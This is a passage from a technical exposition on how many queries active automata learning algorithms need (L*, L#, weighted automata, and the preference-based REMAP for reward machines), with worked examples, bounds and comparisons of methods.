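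The tree may be unbalanced, so the worst case is still of order kn². In the secret codes discussed earlier, for example, each suffix leads to a reward from at most one state, so it can separate only that state from the others, and the tree becomes a single long chain. For the six-state code with eight symbols, 44 of the 48 arrows lead to the state for failed attempts, and confirming each one takes up to five labels. Confirming all 44 therefore takes at most 220 labels, far fewer than the 4,095 needed to find the code without a counterexample.

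TTT, a method from 2014, also uses a discrimination tree, but it replaces long suffixes from counterexamples with shorter ones. This mainly shortens the queries. Its bound on the number of queries is the same as with binary search.

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduced L#, which stores the answers in a tree of all the sequences observed so far instead of a table. Some nodes form the basis, a set of prefixes known to lead to different states. Their immediate successors form the frontier, and the learner has to match each frontier node with a basis state or show that it is a new state.

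Suppose two basis states, p and q, give different outputs for some suffix. When the learner tries this suffix from a frontier node, the result must differ from that of p or q, so each query eliminates at least one candidate. There are about kn frontier nodes, each with at most n candidates, which again gives order kn² queries, plus n log m for the counterexamples.

In practice the number is much smaller. On models of network protocols and bank cards, Vaandrager and colleagues found that L# needed between kn and 4kn queries, or one to four per frontier node. For their largest model, with 66 states and 13 inputs, that range is 858 to 3,432, while kn² is 56,628. These are output queries, and the fastest version of L# also picks each symbol after seeing the previous output, so a teacher who gives one verdict per complete sequence would have to answer more questions.

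The same experiments compared L# with TTT, a related method called ADT, and L* using binary search. L* used the most symbols while learning, and the version of L# that picks symbols one at a time was always among the fastest. When the count included the tests used in place of equivalence queries, the four methods were nearly equal, because testing took most of the effort.

Work from 2026 leaves the bound unchanged and focuses on what the learner knows in advance. Kruger and colleagues adapt L# to systems in which an error is permanent and recognizable, so the learner never needs to extend a sequence that has already failed. They also let the learner use a reference, an automaton that describes which sequences lead to errors. On a 115-state model of a component from a chip-making machine, a learner with a perfect reference needed 8,368 symbols on average. With a budget of a million symbols,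 ordinary L# found only 27 states, and the version that recognized errors but had no reference found 73.

The idea suits reward automata with permanent failures, such as a broken decoration. In the three-state example, suppose the teacher can also answer "no, and nothing added later will help". The learner asks about ε, a and b, then about ba and bb, and gets this answer for the last two. Its first proposal is then correct, so it needs five labels instead of 13 and one equivalence query instead of two. An ordinary "no" wouldn't be enough, because ε and a also earn 0 but can still lead to rewards.

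Wrong advance knowledge can be worse than none. In experiments on models of the TLS security protocol, Kruger and colleagues also tested references with four altered arrows. A learner that relied on these references for which sequences fail learned an incorrect machine in 56% of runs, and one that also relied on them for which sequences succeed did so in every run.

The usual polynomial bound on membership queries depends on the teacher giving a definite answer every time. In the setting of *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, the teacher may instead reply "don't care", which eliminates no candidates. The upper bound then rises to order kN · N^(kN), where k is the number of input symbols and N is the number of states in the smallest automaton that fits the definite answers. For three states and two symbols, that expression is 4,374, though this is only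 an upper bound.

### The fewest queries any learner could need

Since neither kind of query is efficient alone, a lower bound for the combination has to allow for trading one against the other. In their work on lower bounds, Kruger and colleagues prove that for any learner, some machine with n ≥ 3 states and k ≥ 2 symbols requires

labels + (⌈n/2⌉ − 1) · rejected proposals ≥ (k − 1) · ⌊n/2⌋ · (⌈n/2⌉ − 1).

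Here "labels" means output queries, and n is the number of states in a Mealy machine. According to the paper, the result is easy to adapt to automata that accept or reject.

The proof uses machines whose n states form a chain. One of the k symbols moves the machine along the chain, and each of the others takes it from a state in the first half to some state in the second half. This leaves (k − 1)⌊n/2⌋ transitions with unknown destinations and ⌈n/2⌉ possible destinations for each. The teacher can answer so that, for each transition, the learner must either rule out all but one destination with separate membership queries or use an equivalence query. In these machines, one equivalence query therefore replaces at most ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 membership queries.

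For a machine with ten states and eight symbols, and a teacher who returns the shortest counterexamples, m is at most 17 and the right-hand side is 140. A learner that makes at most nine wrong proposals can cover 36 of this with them, so it needs at least 104 output queries. The upper bound is 950 with binary search and 14,670 for the original L*. For large n and k, the best upper bound is about four times the lower bound. Before this result, the best lower bound was (k − 1)n²/16, which gives 44 for the same machine.

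Kruger and colleagues left open whether every learner needs the n log m term. They did show that L# needs it. With k at least n + 1, some machines force L# to make

(k − 3) · n · (n − 1) + (n − 1) · log(m/n − 1)

output queries. For ten states and eleven symbols, the first part is 720, compared with 1,100 for kn². So a sharper analysis of L# can't lower its bound by much, although a different learner might do better. L# may also need all n − 1 rejected proposals, even if the teacher always returns the shortest counterexample.

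A learner can avoid equivalence queries if it knows that short suffixes distinguish all the states. Of 46 benchmark models that Kruger and colleagues examined, 23 needed suffixes of only one symbol, and more than two thirds needed at most two. Their variant of L# tries every continuation of length h + 1 from each state, where h is the assumed length of the longest suffix needed. For n states and k symbols, it makes at most nk^(h+1) output queries. With ten states and eight symbols, that is 640 for h = 1 and 5,120 for h = 2. But the learner cannot check its assumption about h, and if h is too small, the final machine may be wrong.

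### Where counts go wrong

The largest errors usually come from k. With p propositions, k = 2^p, so each additional proposition doubles the main term of the bound. For the four-state Moore machine of the coffee task, (k + 1)n² is 160 with the nine symbols that can occur and 4,112 with all 256.

The dependence on k, the number of symbols, is easy to miss in a diagram, because one arrow labelled "no coffee" may stand for 128 symbols. Some formulas also leave it out. Hsiung and colleagues give the number of distinct sequences in their table as order mn², which treats k as a constant, although their exact expression has a factor of k + 1. Better algorithms can't remove this dependence, because Kruger and colleagues prove that even for two-state machines, any learner needs at least k queries in the worst case. With 256 symbols, that can mean 256 queries.

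Query counts can also be misleading when sequences are hard to produce. Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, give the example of "red, blue, red". To label it, an agent has to find a path through its environment that produces exactly those events, then see what reward it gets. They describe an earlier method that records a "no" after too many failed attempts. One membership query can therefore take many attempts, and if the agent misses a path that exists, the wrong label can lead to a wrong automaton.

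Stored answers are another source of error in these counts. The finished table above can be counted as 18 cells, 14 distinct sequences or 13 questions. If the teacher answers output queries, five queries (ab, bbb, baab, babab and babbb) return every label in the table except that of ε. All four counts are correct, but a person giving verdicts would have to give 13. The survey *Model Learning* (2019) notes that table-based learners store their answers and learners with discrimination trees do not, so a published count for a tree may include repeated questions.

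Stored answers can save equivalence queries too. In an example from the University of Oxford, the target accepts sequences in which the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The teacher rejects the first two proposals with the same counterexample, bbb. A learner that checked each proposal against its stored answers would reject the second one itself and need two equivalence queries instead of three. L# always makes this check before an equivalence query.

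Authors differ on whether to count the equivalence query that the teacher accepts. The Oxford notes include it and give a limit of n, while Kruger and colleagues count only rejections and give n − 1. This changes the bound by only one query, but in an experiment that replaces equivalence queries with tests, the accepted query can account for most of the testing, because a correct proposal has to pass every test. Kruger and colleagues leave this last check out of their 2026 measurements, as is standard, so the 8,368 symbols for the 115-state model do not include those used to confirm that the result was correct.

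## Counting value queries

L* works unchanged with value queries if the teacher gives each sequence one of V levels for its final outcome. The table cells then hold levels instead of labels, and prefixes with equal rows still count as the same state. If the teacher gives the total reward instead, the table may never close, and counting the queries requires linear algebra.

### Levels instead of labels

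Suppose a task has three stages, which require the events a, b and a in that order. The level starts at 0 and rises by one with each completed stage, up to 3. Any other event leaves it unchanged. The machine has four states, one for each level.

The learner starts by querying ε, a and b, which have levels 0, 1 and 0. Level 1 is new, so the learner adds a to S and queries aa (level 1) and ab (level 2). It then adds ab and queries aba (level 3) and abb (level 2). Finally, it adds aba and queries abaa and abab (both level 3). The table is now closed with a single column, and the first proposal is correct.

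Now suppose the teacher says only whether all three stages are complete. The first three answers are "no", so the learner proposes a machine that always outputs 0. The teacher returns the counterexample aba. After adding aba and its prefixes, the learner needs two more columns, a and ba, to separate the three unfinished states.

| | Four levels | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | ε | ε, a, ba |
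| Distinct sequences | 9 | 19 |
| Equivalence queries | 1 | 2 |

The column for ε sorts the n states into V groups, and every later column splits at least one group, so the table has at most n − V + 1 columns. For a learner that uses binary search, this lowers the limit on table cells from (k + 1)n² to (k + 1)n(n − V + 1). With ten states and eight symbols, the limit is 810 cells for two levels (V = 2) and 450 for six.

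Levels save far more when they show partial progress. The six-state code with eight symbols can take 4,095 labels to find. If the teacher's level shows how many symbols are correct so far, the learner can find them one at a time. Each position takes at most seven queries, so the whole code takes at most 28.

More reward levels can also mean more states. Rens, Raskin and colleagues describe a treasure hunt in *Online Learning of non-Markovian Reward Models*. An agent buys a map and then either buys equipment for a reward of 80 or hires a guide for 70. Finding the treasure pays 80 with the equipment and 95 with the guide. Their reward machine has five states. If the teacher said only whether each step earned something, the states for "has equipment" and "has a guide" would be indistinguishable, and four states would be enough.

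Rens and colleagues run L* with rewards in the table and give a bound of order k² + kmn². The k² term appears because a table for Mealy machines usually starts with a column for every symbol.

### Why total rewards need a different table

If a one-state reward machine gives a reward of 1 for every b and 0 for every a, the total reward of a sequence is the number of b's in it. The prefixes ε, b, bb and bbb have totals 0, 1, 2 and 3, so their rows all differ, and L* would keep adding states forever.

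Subtraction solves this problem, because the total for aab minus the total for aa is the reward for the last b. A learner that knows the totals come from a reward machine can work out any final outcome from two totals, so it needs at most twice as many value queries as before. It often needs fewer because the table already contains many of the shorter sequences.

*An L* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues, 2024) builds the same idea into the table. Its algorithm treats two rows as the same state if one is a constant multiple of the other. Other operations can take the place of multiplication, and with addition the algorithm merges rows that differ by a constant. The totals after ε and after b always differ by 1, so the two prefixes share a state. Three value queries (ε, a and b) are then enough to propose the correct one-state machine.

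Both methods reconstruct a machine that is in one state at a time. A more general kind of automaton can sometimes describe the same totals with far fewer states.

### Weighted automata and the Hankel matrix

A weighted automaton of size r keeps a list of r numbers instead of a single current state. Each symbol multiplies the list by a fixed r × r matrix, and a final set of weights turns the list into one value. In the notation of Kaznatcheev and Panangaden (2020), in *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable*, the value of a sequence σ₁…σₘ is

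f(σ₁…σₘ) = αᵀ · M(σ₁) · … · M(σₘ) · ω,

where α is the initial list and ω holds the final weights.

For any n-state Moore machine, a weighted automaton of size n + 1 computes the total reward. The first n entries of its state vector are 1 for the machine's current state and 0 for every other state, and the last entry is the running total. Each symbol's matrix moves the 1 to the new state and adds that state's output to the total.

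The Hankel matrix of f is an infinite observation table with a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix. The entry for prefix u and suffix v is f(uv), the value of the joined sequence. This is a corner of the matrix for the task that pays 1 for every b:

| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix b | Suffix bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| bb | 2 | 3 | 4 |

No two rows are equal, but the third is twice the second minus the first. Every other row of the full matrix is also a linear combination of the rows for ε and b. The rank r of a matrix is the smallest number of rows whose linear combinations give all the others, so here r = 2.

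The rank replaces the number of states because of a theorem by Fliess, which Balle and Mohri prove in their survey *Learning Weighted Automata*. The rank r is finite exactly when some weighted automaton computes f, and the smallest such automaton has size r. One direction is easy to see. After reading a prefix, an automaton of size s holds s numbers, and these determine the whole row, so the rank can't be greater than s.

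To rebuild the automaton, the learner needs r prefixes and r suffixes whose r × r block of values has full rank. Bisht, Bshouty and Mazzawi, in *On Optimal Learning Algorithms for Multiplicity Automata*, give the formula. If N is the block and M_σ is the same block with the symbol σ inserted between prefix and suffix, the matrix for σ is M_σN⁻¹. For the prefixes and suffixes ε and b:

- N has rows (0, 1) and (1, 2).
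- M_a is the same as N, so the matrix for a leaves the list unchanged.
- M_b has rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), so the matrix for b has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 2).

The initial list is (1, 0) and the final weights are 0 and 1. After one b the list is (0, 1), after two it is (−1, 2), and after three it is (−2, 3), which gives the totals 1, 2 and 3.

### Finding the rows and columns

The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Weighted Automata over a Field* describe how a learner can find a suitable block, starting with ε as the only prefix and suffix. This starting point fails if the empty sequence has value 0, so Kaznatcheev and Panangaden add 1 to every value and correct for it at the end.

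With this addition, the values of ε, a and b are 1, 1 and 2. The learner has only one row to build from, so it treats the row for b as twice the row for ε. Its first proposal therefore doubles the value with every b. This is correct for a single b but gives 4 for bb, whose correct value is 3.

The teacher returns bb. The proposal is correct after the first b and wrong after the second, so the learner adds b as both a prefix and a suffix. The block now has rank 2, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the second proposal is correct. In total, the learner uses eight distinct sequences and two equivalence queries.

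Each counterexample raises the rank of the block by one, which limits the number of equivalence queries as in L*. *Learning behaviors of automata from multiplicity and equivalence queries* (Bergadano and Varricchio, 1994) gave the first polynomial algorithm of this kind, for rational weights. *Learning functions represented as multiplicity automata* (Beimel, Bergadano and colleagues) later reduced the number of queries. According to Bisht and colleagues, the improved algorithm needs at most r + 1 equivalence queries and order (k + log m)r² value queries.

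The first part of the bound comes from the (k + 1)r² cells of the final block and its extensions. The second comes from binary search. Each step of the search needs one answer in L*, but here the learner has to check its whole list of numbers, so a step needs one value for each suffix found so far. Over all counterexamples, this adds up to at most r(r − 1)/2 · log₂ m values.

For a Moore machine with ten states and eight symbols, r is at most 11. If no counterexample is longer than 32 symbols, the limit is 1,089 + 275 = 1,364 values. Running L* on differences between totals takes at most twice 950, or 1,900. The version that Balle and Mohri present stores every suffix of part of each counterexample instead of searching for a single suffix. Its bound is of order kr²m, or about 32,000.

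Bisht and colleagues also prove a lower bound. The matrices for k symbols contain kr² numbers, and each answer can determine at most one of them. The choice of basis accounts for r² of these numbers, so a learner that works for every number system needs at least (k − 1)r² queries of both kinds combined, or 847 for r = 11 and k = 8. For a learner designed for one particular number system, the proven minimum is about a quarter of this. Neither minimum applies directly to reward machines, because their matrices have a special form that a learner may be able to exploit.

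A learner can also make fewer equivalence queries by making more value queries. Bisht and colleagues have it test each proposal on all short continuations before showing it to the teacher. With r = 64 and two symbols, testing continuations of up to six symbols reduces the equivalence queries from 65 to about 11, but raises the value queries from about 12,000 to as many as half a million.

The rank can be much smaller than the number of states. Suppose a machine reads 0s and 1s and gives a reward of 1 whenever the current symbol and the one ten steps earlier are both 1. A reward machine must store the last ten symbols, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2,048 arrows. A weighted automaton that Kaznatcheev and Panangaden use in a proof computes the total reward with 12 states, because it counts pairs of 1s without storing all ten symbols. For r = 12, the limit is 762 values if counterexamples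 have at most 32 symbols. Their proof uses arithmetic modulo 2 and shows that weighted automata can be exponentially smaller even than nondeterministic automata, which can follow several paths at once.

### Rounded totals and five-point ratings

These bounds assume that the teacher states every total exactly, which can give the learner an unrealistic amount of information. If three arrows have rewards of 1, 100 and 10,000, the learner can tell from a total of 30,201 that the sequence used the first arrow once, the second twice and the third three times, provided it used each fewer than 100 times. A person who estimates the total as "about 30,000" reveals only the third count.

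Small errors also break the rank argument. In the corner of the Hankel matrix above, changing the total for bbbb from 4 to 5 raises the rank from 2 to 3, so the learner adds a state that does not exist. Balle and Mohri point out that random errors typically give a block full rank, however large it is. The learner would then find a new "state" each time it added a row and a column.

Consistent rounding does limited but serious damage. If the teacher rounds the number of b's to the nearest ten, the rank rises from 2 to 11, because the automaton also has to track how close the total is to the next rounding point. The number of cells, (k + 1)r², increases from 12 to 363.

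The usual remedy is singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent components and ranks them by size. Balle and Mohri keep only the largest components, whose number the user must choose, and treat the rest as noise. If this number equals the true rank, the errors in the learned weights shrink in proportion to the errors in the answers, but the automaton is only approximately correct.

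How much error this method can tolerate depends on the size of the true matrix's smallest component, which is its smallest nonzero singular value. Balle, Carreras and colleagues (2013) explain in *Spectral learning of weighted automata* that such algorithms use this value as a measure of how hard an automaton is to learn. For the block with rows (0, 1) and (1, 2), it is 0.41, but errors of half a point in each answer can add a component of size 1. For a block with ten prefixes and ten suffixes, from ε to nine b's, it is 8.4, and the same errors add a component of size at most 5. The larger block tolerates these errors but requires queries for 19 distinct sequences instead of three.

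A five-point rating of the total has a different problem, because every total above a certain point gets the top rating. Suppose the teacher gives 1 point for no b's, 2 for one b, and so on up to 5 for four or more. The rank is then 5, and plain L* can learn the ratings exactly with a five-state machine, but that machine gives four b's and forty b's the same rating.

Ratings work better for final outcomes. If the teacher always gives the same rating to the same reward level, the learner is learning a machine with at most five levels. Merging levels cannot increase the number of states, so the usual L* bounds hold. Each rating provides up to log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, while a comparison that allows ties provides up to 1.6. However, a person may give the same rating to two different reward levels, such as gold and platinum.

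The ratings have to be consistent. In the three-stage task, suppose the teacher mistakenly rates abb as level 1 instead of 2. The learner infers that a second b undoes a stage. A counterexample may make it create a separate state for abb, but that state will still have level 1, because L* stores the answer and never repeats the query.

### When the environment gives the reward

The answers can come from an environment instead of a person. In the work of Rens and colleagues, an agent produces each sequence in its environment and observes the exact rewards. It knows how its actions affect the environment but does not know the reward function.

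Rens and colleagues offer two ways to plan an attempt at a sequence. The first maximizes the probability p of producing the sequence, and the agent starts again as soon as a wrong event occurs. This takes 1/p attempts on average. If p is 5%, the agent needs 20 attempts on average, and 59 for a 95% chance of at least one success. The second minimizes the expected number of steps, including those lost to restarts. They use the second in their experiments, where the two tasks took 835 and 850 value queries on average.

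Each successful attempt can answer several queries, because the agent sees a reward after every event. In the three-stage task, producing abaa also gives the values of a, ab and aba. Five runs (abaa, abab, abb, aa and b) cover every sequence in the table except ε. At 20 attempts per run, these runs still take about 100 episodes for a four-state machine.

If the agent does not know how the environment works, it has to learn that too. Velasquez and colleagues describe a method by Xu and others that treats each query as its own reinforcement learning task. The agent earns a separate reward for observing the query's events in the correct order.

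The environment cannot answer an equivalence query directly. Rens and colleagues' agent instead acts on its current proposal until an observed reward contradicts it. An expert also specifies an average reward that the agent should be able to achieve. If the best plan under the current proposal falls short of this figure, the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. As long as the figure is achievable, the agent will eventually learn a machine whose best plan has a predicted average reward at least that high, though the machine may not be the correct one. If the figure is too high, the agent never stops looking for counterexamples.

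Random rewards multiply the number of queries again, because each cell now needs more than one observation. Velasquez and colleagues store how often each reward occurred and treat two cells as different only if the frequencies differ enough. In their version of the coffee task, 10% of deliveries earn nothing because the coffee is weak. By their formula, a learner that has taken 20,000 samples in total needs about 76 observations of each cell to distinguish a 90% chance of a reward from no chance. Distinguishing a 90% chance from certainty takes about 6,100 observations of each cell.

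## Counting comparisons of final outcomes

To tell states apart, the learner only needs to know which entries in its observation table are equal, which it can learn from comparisons that allow ties. The table therefore doesn't need labels or values. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Learning Reward Machines through Preference Queries over Sequences*, used this idea to build a version of L* called REMAP (Reward Machine Acquisition from Preferences). Hsiung and colleagues presented it at the verification conference CAV in 2025.

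### The steps of REMAP

The teacher compares final outcomes, can declare a tie, and gives strong feedback with each counterexample. The learner knows the possible reward levels from the start, but not which sequences receive them.

1. Fill the table. Each new sequence gets its own variable, which stands for its unknown reward. The learner sorts the new sequences with a randomized quicksort, asking the teacher for every comparison, and merges them into the sorted list of earlier sequences.
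2. Merge variables. When two sequences tie, the learner puts their variables in one group and writes a single variable for the whole group throughout the table. After this step, the table contains at most V different variables.
3. Check that the table is consistent and closed, as in L*. Two entries count as equal if they hold the same variable. If the check fails, the learner adds a column or a prefix and returns to step 1.
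4. Build an automaton from the distinct rows. Its outputs are still variables, so a constraint solver, a program that finds values to satisfy a list of conditions, gives each variable one of the possible levels.
5. Propose the automaton. If the teacher rejects it, the learner adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to S, fills the table again, and gives the counterexample's whole group the reward that the teacher reported. It then returns to step 3.

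The solver only has to assign levels to the groups. The groups are already in order, so any increasing levels work if they are consistent with those the teacher has revealed. The states and transitions come from the table alone.

### The three-state example with comparisons

In the three-state example, the possible levels are 0 and 1. The learner can skip the quicksort and compare every new sequence with ε to check whether the sequence is better than nothing happening. The variable for ε's group is p, and the variable for b's group is q.

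| Step | New sequences | Answers | Comparisons so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the first table | a, b | a ties, b is better | 2 |
| Close it by adding b to S | ba, bb | both tie | 4 |
| Add the counterexample bab and its prefixes | bab, baa, baba, babb | all tie | 8 |
| Add the suffix b | ab, bbb, baab, babab, babbb | ab is better, the rest tie | 13 |

After four comparisons, the table has two distinct rows, p and q, with p below q. The only levels that fit are p = 0 and q = 1, so the first proposal is the same two-state machine as with labels. The teacher rejects it, giving the counterexample bab, which has a reward of 0. In the finished table, ε has the row (p, q), b has (q, p) and ba has (p, p). These three rows are the states of the second proposal, which the teacher accepts.

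The learner makes 13 comparisons, the same as the number of labels L* needs. It could save one comparison by reading the feedback first, because a reward of 0 already puts bab in p's group. Comparisons work like labels here because, once the learner has a sequence known to earn 0, comparing another sequence with it reveals whether the other one earns 0 or 1.

This shortcut depends on knowing that there are only two levels. Both b and ab are better than ε, but the learner never compares them with each other. It infers that they tie because both must be at the higher level.

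### Why every rejection makes progress

A rejected proposal has either too few states or a wrong reward level, and the learner can find out which with a single comparison. Let c be the counterexample and s the stored prefix for the state the proposed machine reaches after reading c.

If c and s tie, the machine puts c in the right group but gives that group the wrong level. The feedback corrects the level for the whole group, and the solver must use the corrected level from then on. If c and s do not tie, the machine treats two distinct states as one. By the same argument as for L*, no machine with the current number of states can fit the enlarged table, so the next proposal has at least one more state. The feedback may also reveal a new level in this case. Hsiung and colleagues reach the same conclusion with more cases, divided by whether c was already in the table and which group it joins.

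They then track two numbers, the states in the proposal and the levels that the learner knows for certain. These begin at 1 and 0 and can rise no further than n and V. Every rejection raises at least one of them, and the distance from (1, 0) to (n, V) is n − 1 + V steps. The learner therefore makes at most

n + V − 1

equivalence queries.

This limit also covers the query that the teacher accepts, because no separate rejection is needed to correct the last level. If the machine uses all V levels, their order determines every level as soon as the table contains V groups. If a counterexample introduces the last group, it also introduces a new state, so one rejection accounts for two steps. If the machine uses fewer than V levels, there are fewer to correct. The teacher therefore rejects at most n + V − 2 proposals.

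V is the number of levels the learner has been told are possible. For a ten-point scale, V = 10 even if the machine uses only two of the points. If the machine uses every possible level, V is at most n, because each state has one output. The limit is then at most 2n − 1 equivalence queries, compared with n for L*.

### From sequences to comparisons

The size of the table follows as it did for L*, except that there can be more counterexamples. Hsiung and colleagues allow for n + V − 1 of them, so the number of distinct sequences is at most

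(n + m(n + V − 1)) · (1 + k) · n.

For the three-state example, with n = 3, V = 2, k = 2 and m = 3, the limit is 135 comparisons. The run above needed 14. Leaving out the accepted proposal, which produces no counterexample, lowers the limit to 108. Most of the remaining gap arises, as with L*, because the teacher returned only one counterexample.

For constant k, this limit is of order mn². Sorting N sequences with quicksort takes on the order of N ln N comparisons, so Hsiung and colleagues arrive at order mn² ln(mn²) comparisons. They also describe a simpler version of REMAP that compares every pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons.

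The following table shows the results of these formulas for the 14 sequences in the example and for the upper limit of 17,730 sequences, which is for ten states, eight symbols, two levels and counterexamples of up to 17 symbols. The limit for L* is 14,670 sequences.

| Method | 14 sequences | 17,730 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 91 | 157 million |
| N ln N | 37 | 173,000 |
| One comparison for each sequence after the first | 13 | 17,729 |

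The middle row gives only the order of growth, without the constant factor, and it leaves out the merging. To merge a few new sequences into a long sorted list, the learner may have to step through the entire list, possibly each time the table grows. In the ten-state case the table can grow about 20 times, so the merges could take as many comparisons as the sorting. Merging with a list of groups instead of single sequences easily fixes this, because that list never has more than V entries.

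### Placing sequences instead of sorting them

Sorting solves a harder problem than the table requires. The learner only needs to know each sequence's level, and the number of levels does not grow with the number of sequences in the table, so the logarithm of N can be removed.

Suppose the learner has one sequence from each level, in order. It compares a new sequence with the one in the middle. A tie settles the matter, and any other answer leaves only the levels above or only those below, so the learner repeats the step there. If only one level is left, it needs no comparison. One comparison can therefore handle three levels: the middle one and one on each side. Two comparisons can handle seven, three can handle 15, and c comparisons can handle 2^(c+1) − 1. Placing a sequence among V levels takes at most

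⌈log₂(V + 1)⌉ − 1

comparisons. This is one comparison for two or three levels and two for four to seven.

With three reward levels, a comparison gives as much information as a value query. In the mining task, where the levels are nothing, gold and platinum, the learner compares each new sequence with one that delivers gold. The answers "worse", "tie" and "better" then identify nothing, gold and platinum respectively. With more levels, a comparison gives less information than a value query, and the number of comparisons grows with log₂ V instead of log₃ V because a tie only ever identifies one level. The same is true of Wissmann's number-guessing game.

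The formula assumes that the learner has already seen every level. Until then, a new sequence may also belong above, below or between the known levels. Placing it among L known levels then takes up to ⌈log₂(L + 1)⌉ comparisons, exactly one more than if those were all the levels. Even if the learner never finds out how many levels there are, the total is at most N · ⌈log₂(V + 1)⌉, where V is the number of levels in use. With two possible levels, the extra comparison is never needed, because while the learner has seen only one level, a single comparison shows whether a new sequence belongs to it.

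| Levels | Most comparisons per sequence, all levels seen | Most if there may be others | Average for quicksort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 3 | 4 | 4.1 |

The last column is for a quicksort that sets aside every sequence tied with its current reference point, assuming a long list and equally common levels. Its values do not depend on N either. So the logarithm makes the published bound too high even for a learner that sorts, provided it uses ties. Hsiung and colleagues' measured counts, about 0.21 · N ln N, would be 1.7 comparisons per sequence for a table of 3,000.

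Choosing a good order for the comparisons can keep their number below the worst case. In the three-stage task, whose levels run from 0 to 3, most events leave the level unchanged, so the learner first compares each new sequence with the same sequence minus its last event. It finds that a is better than ε, ab better than a, and aba better than ab. Each time, the better sequence ranks above everything seen so far, so it must belong to a new level. The other five sequences in the table (b, aa, abb, abaa and abab) all tie with their shortened versions. Eight comparisons therefore fill a table that took nine value queries. Because all four levels are present, their order determines their values, and the learner's first proposal is correct.

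A learner can sometimes place two sequences with one comparison. If there are two reward levels and the teacher says that x is better than y, then x earns the higher reward and y the lower. If they tie, the learner can treat them as one sequence and compare it with the next unplaced sequence. When the two levels are equally likely and the sequences' rewards are independent, repeating this until a comparison is not a tie places three sequences with two comparisons on average, so the learner needs a third fewer comparisons than labels. This matches the earlier figure of 1.5 bits per comparison. In the three-state example, most sequences earn 0, and the method would save only one comparison, by comparing ab with bbb.

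The learner can also avoid storing every prefix of a counterexample. The binary search for a useful suffix works with comparisons, because each step only has to establish whether a sequence ties with the last one in the search. That takes one comparison, whatever the number of levels. With ten states, eight symbols, two levels and m = 17, the costs are:

- at most 899 comparisons to fill 900 table cells;
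- at most 45 for nine binary searches of five steps each;
- at most 10 to find out whether each rejection is due to a missing state or a wrong level.

The total is 954, compared with a limit of 950 labels and with 173,000 for N ln N on the larger table.

As with value queries, more levels mean fewer columns, but each cell takes more comparisons. With ten states and eight symbols, filling the table takes at most 810 comparisons for two levels, 720 for three and 900 for six. The figure for six levels is twice the corresponding number of value queries.

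### Inconsistent answers

All these counts assume that a comparison can result in a tie, because without ties the table never closes. They also assume that the answers are consistent, and mistakes are hardest to detect with the method that uses the fewest comparisons.

If the learner compares each sequence only once, with a sequence it has already placed, the teacher's answers can't contradict one another. Suppose the teacher in the three-state example says by mistake that ab ties with ε. Every later proposal then outputs 0 for ab. The teacher may return other counterexamples first, and the learner can build a machine with as many as five states to fit them. At that point the machine is wrong only about ab, so the teacher has to return ab as the counterexample, with a reward of 1. The solver then finds no solution, because ab is in the same group as ε, which has a reward of 0. The learner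 now knows that some answer was wrong, but not which one.

Comparing every pair would have revealed the error sooner, because b ties with ab and is better than ε. Another way to check for errors, which uses fewer comparisons, is to repeat a sample of the original comparisons against a second sequence from the same level.

In *PALS*, Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues do not assume that answers stay fixed. Their L*-style learner finds strategies for goal-directed games, and the source of its preferences can change as it makes more queries. For example, if a proposed strategy breaks a safety rule, a separate component corrects the preferences. Answers stored in a table may then be out of date, so the bounds for REMAP do not apply.

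### What strong feedback is worth

REMAP uses the feedback to find the numerical values, which comparisons don't determine. The number of comparisons this saves depends on how many of the possible levels the machine uses.

Suppose the three-state machine outputs 1 and 3 instead of 0 and 1, and the learner is told only that the levels are among 0, 1, 2 and 3. Four comparisons establish that p is below q, which leaves six possible pairs of levels. If the solver picks 0 and 1, the teacher can return ε with a reward of 1, which fixes p at 1 and leaves 2 or 3 for q. If the solver then picks 2, the teacher can return b with a reward of 3. Both levels are correct after these two rejections, and the third rejection, with bab, shows an error in the states.

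With weak feedback, the teacher says only that the proposed reward is wrong. The solver might then go through the following pairs:

| Proposed p and q | Counterexample | What the learner finds out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | ε | p is not 2 |
| 0 and 1 | b | q is not 1 |
| 0 and 2 | b | q is not 2 |
| 0 and 3 | ε | p is not 0 |

Only 1 and 3 are left, after four rejections instead of two.

In general, suppose there are L possible levels and the table contains V groups, one for each level in use. Each group has L − V + 1 candidate levels, because the groups above and below it need levels too. A weak rejection eliminates one candidate for one group, so correcting the levels can take V(L − V) rejections. With strong feedback, it takes at most V. For a ten-point scale on which the machine uses four points, the limits are 24 rejections with weak feedback and 4 with strong feedback.

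Hsiung and colleagues also mention feedback of intermediate strength, which narrows the true level to a subset. For example, the teacher might say whether the reward should be higher or lower. The solver can then propose the middle candidate for each group, and with seven candidates it is wrong at most twice per group. This lowers the limit from 24 to eight.

If L equals V, the formula gives zero, and the kind of feedback makes no difference once all the groups are in the table. With two levels, the kind of feedback never makes a difference.

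If the teacher can state rewards, it is more efficient for the learner to ask for one value from each group as soon as the group appears. These V value queries eliminate every rejection that is only about levels, leaving at most n − 1 rejections.

A learner that only needs the correct ranking can do without numerical values. To reject a proposed machine, the teacher must return two sequences that the machine ranks wrongly. The learner compares each sequence with the stored prefix for the state the proposed machine reaches after reading it. If both tied with their prefixes, the machine would have ranked them correctly, so at least one does not tie, and that sequence reveals a missing state. Every rejection therefore adds a state, so n equivalence queries are enough.

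### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

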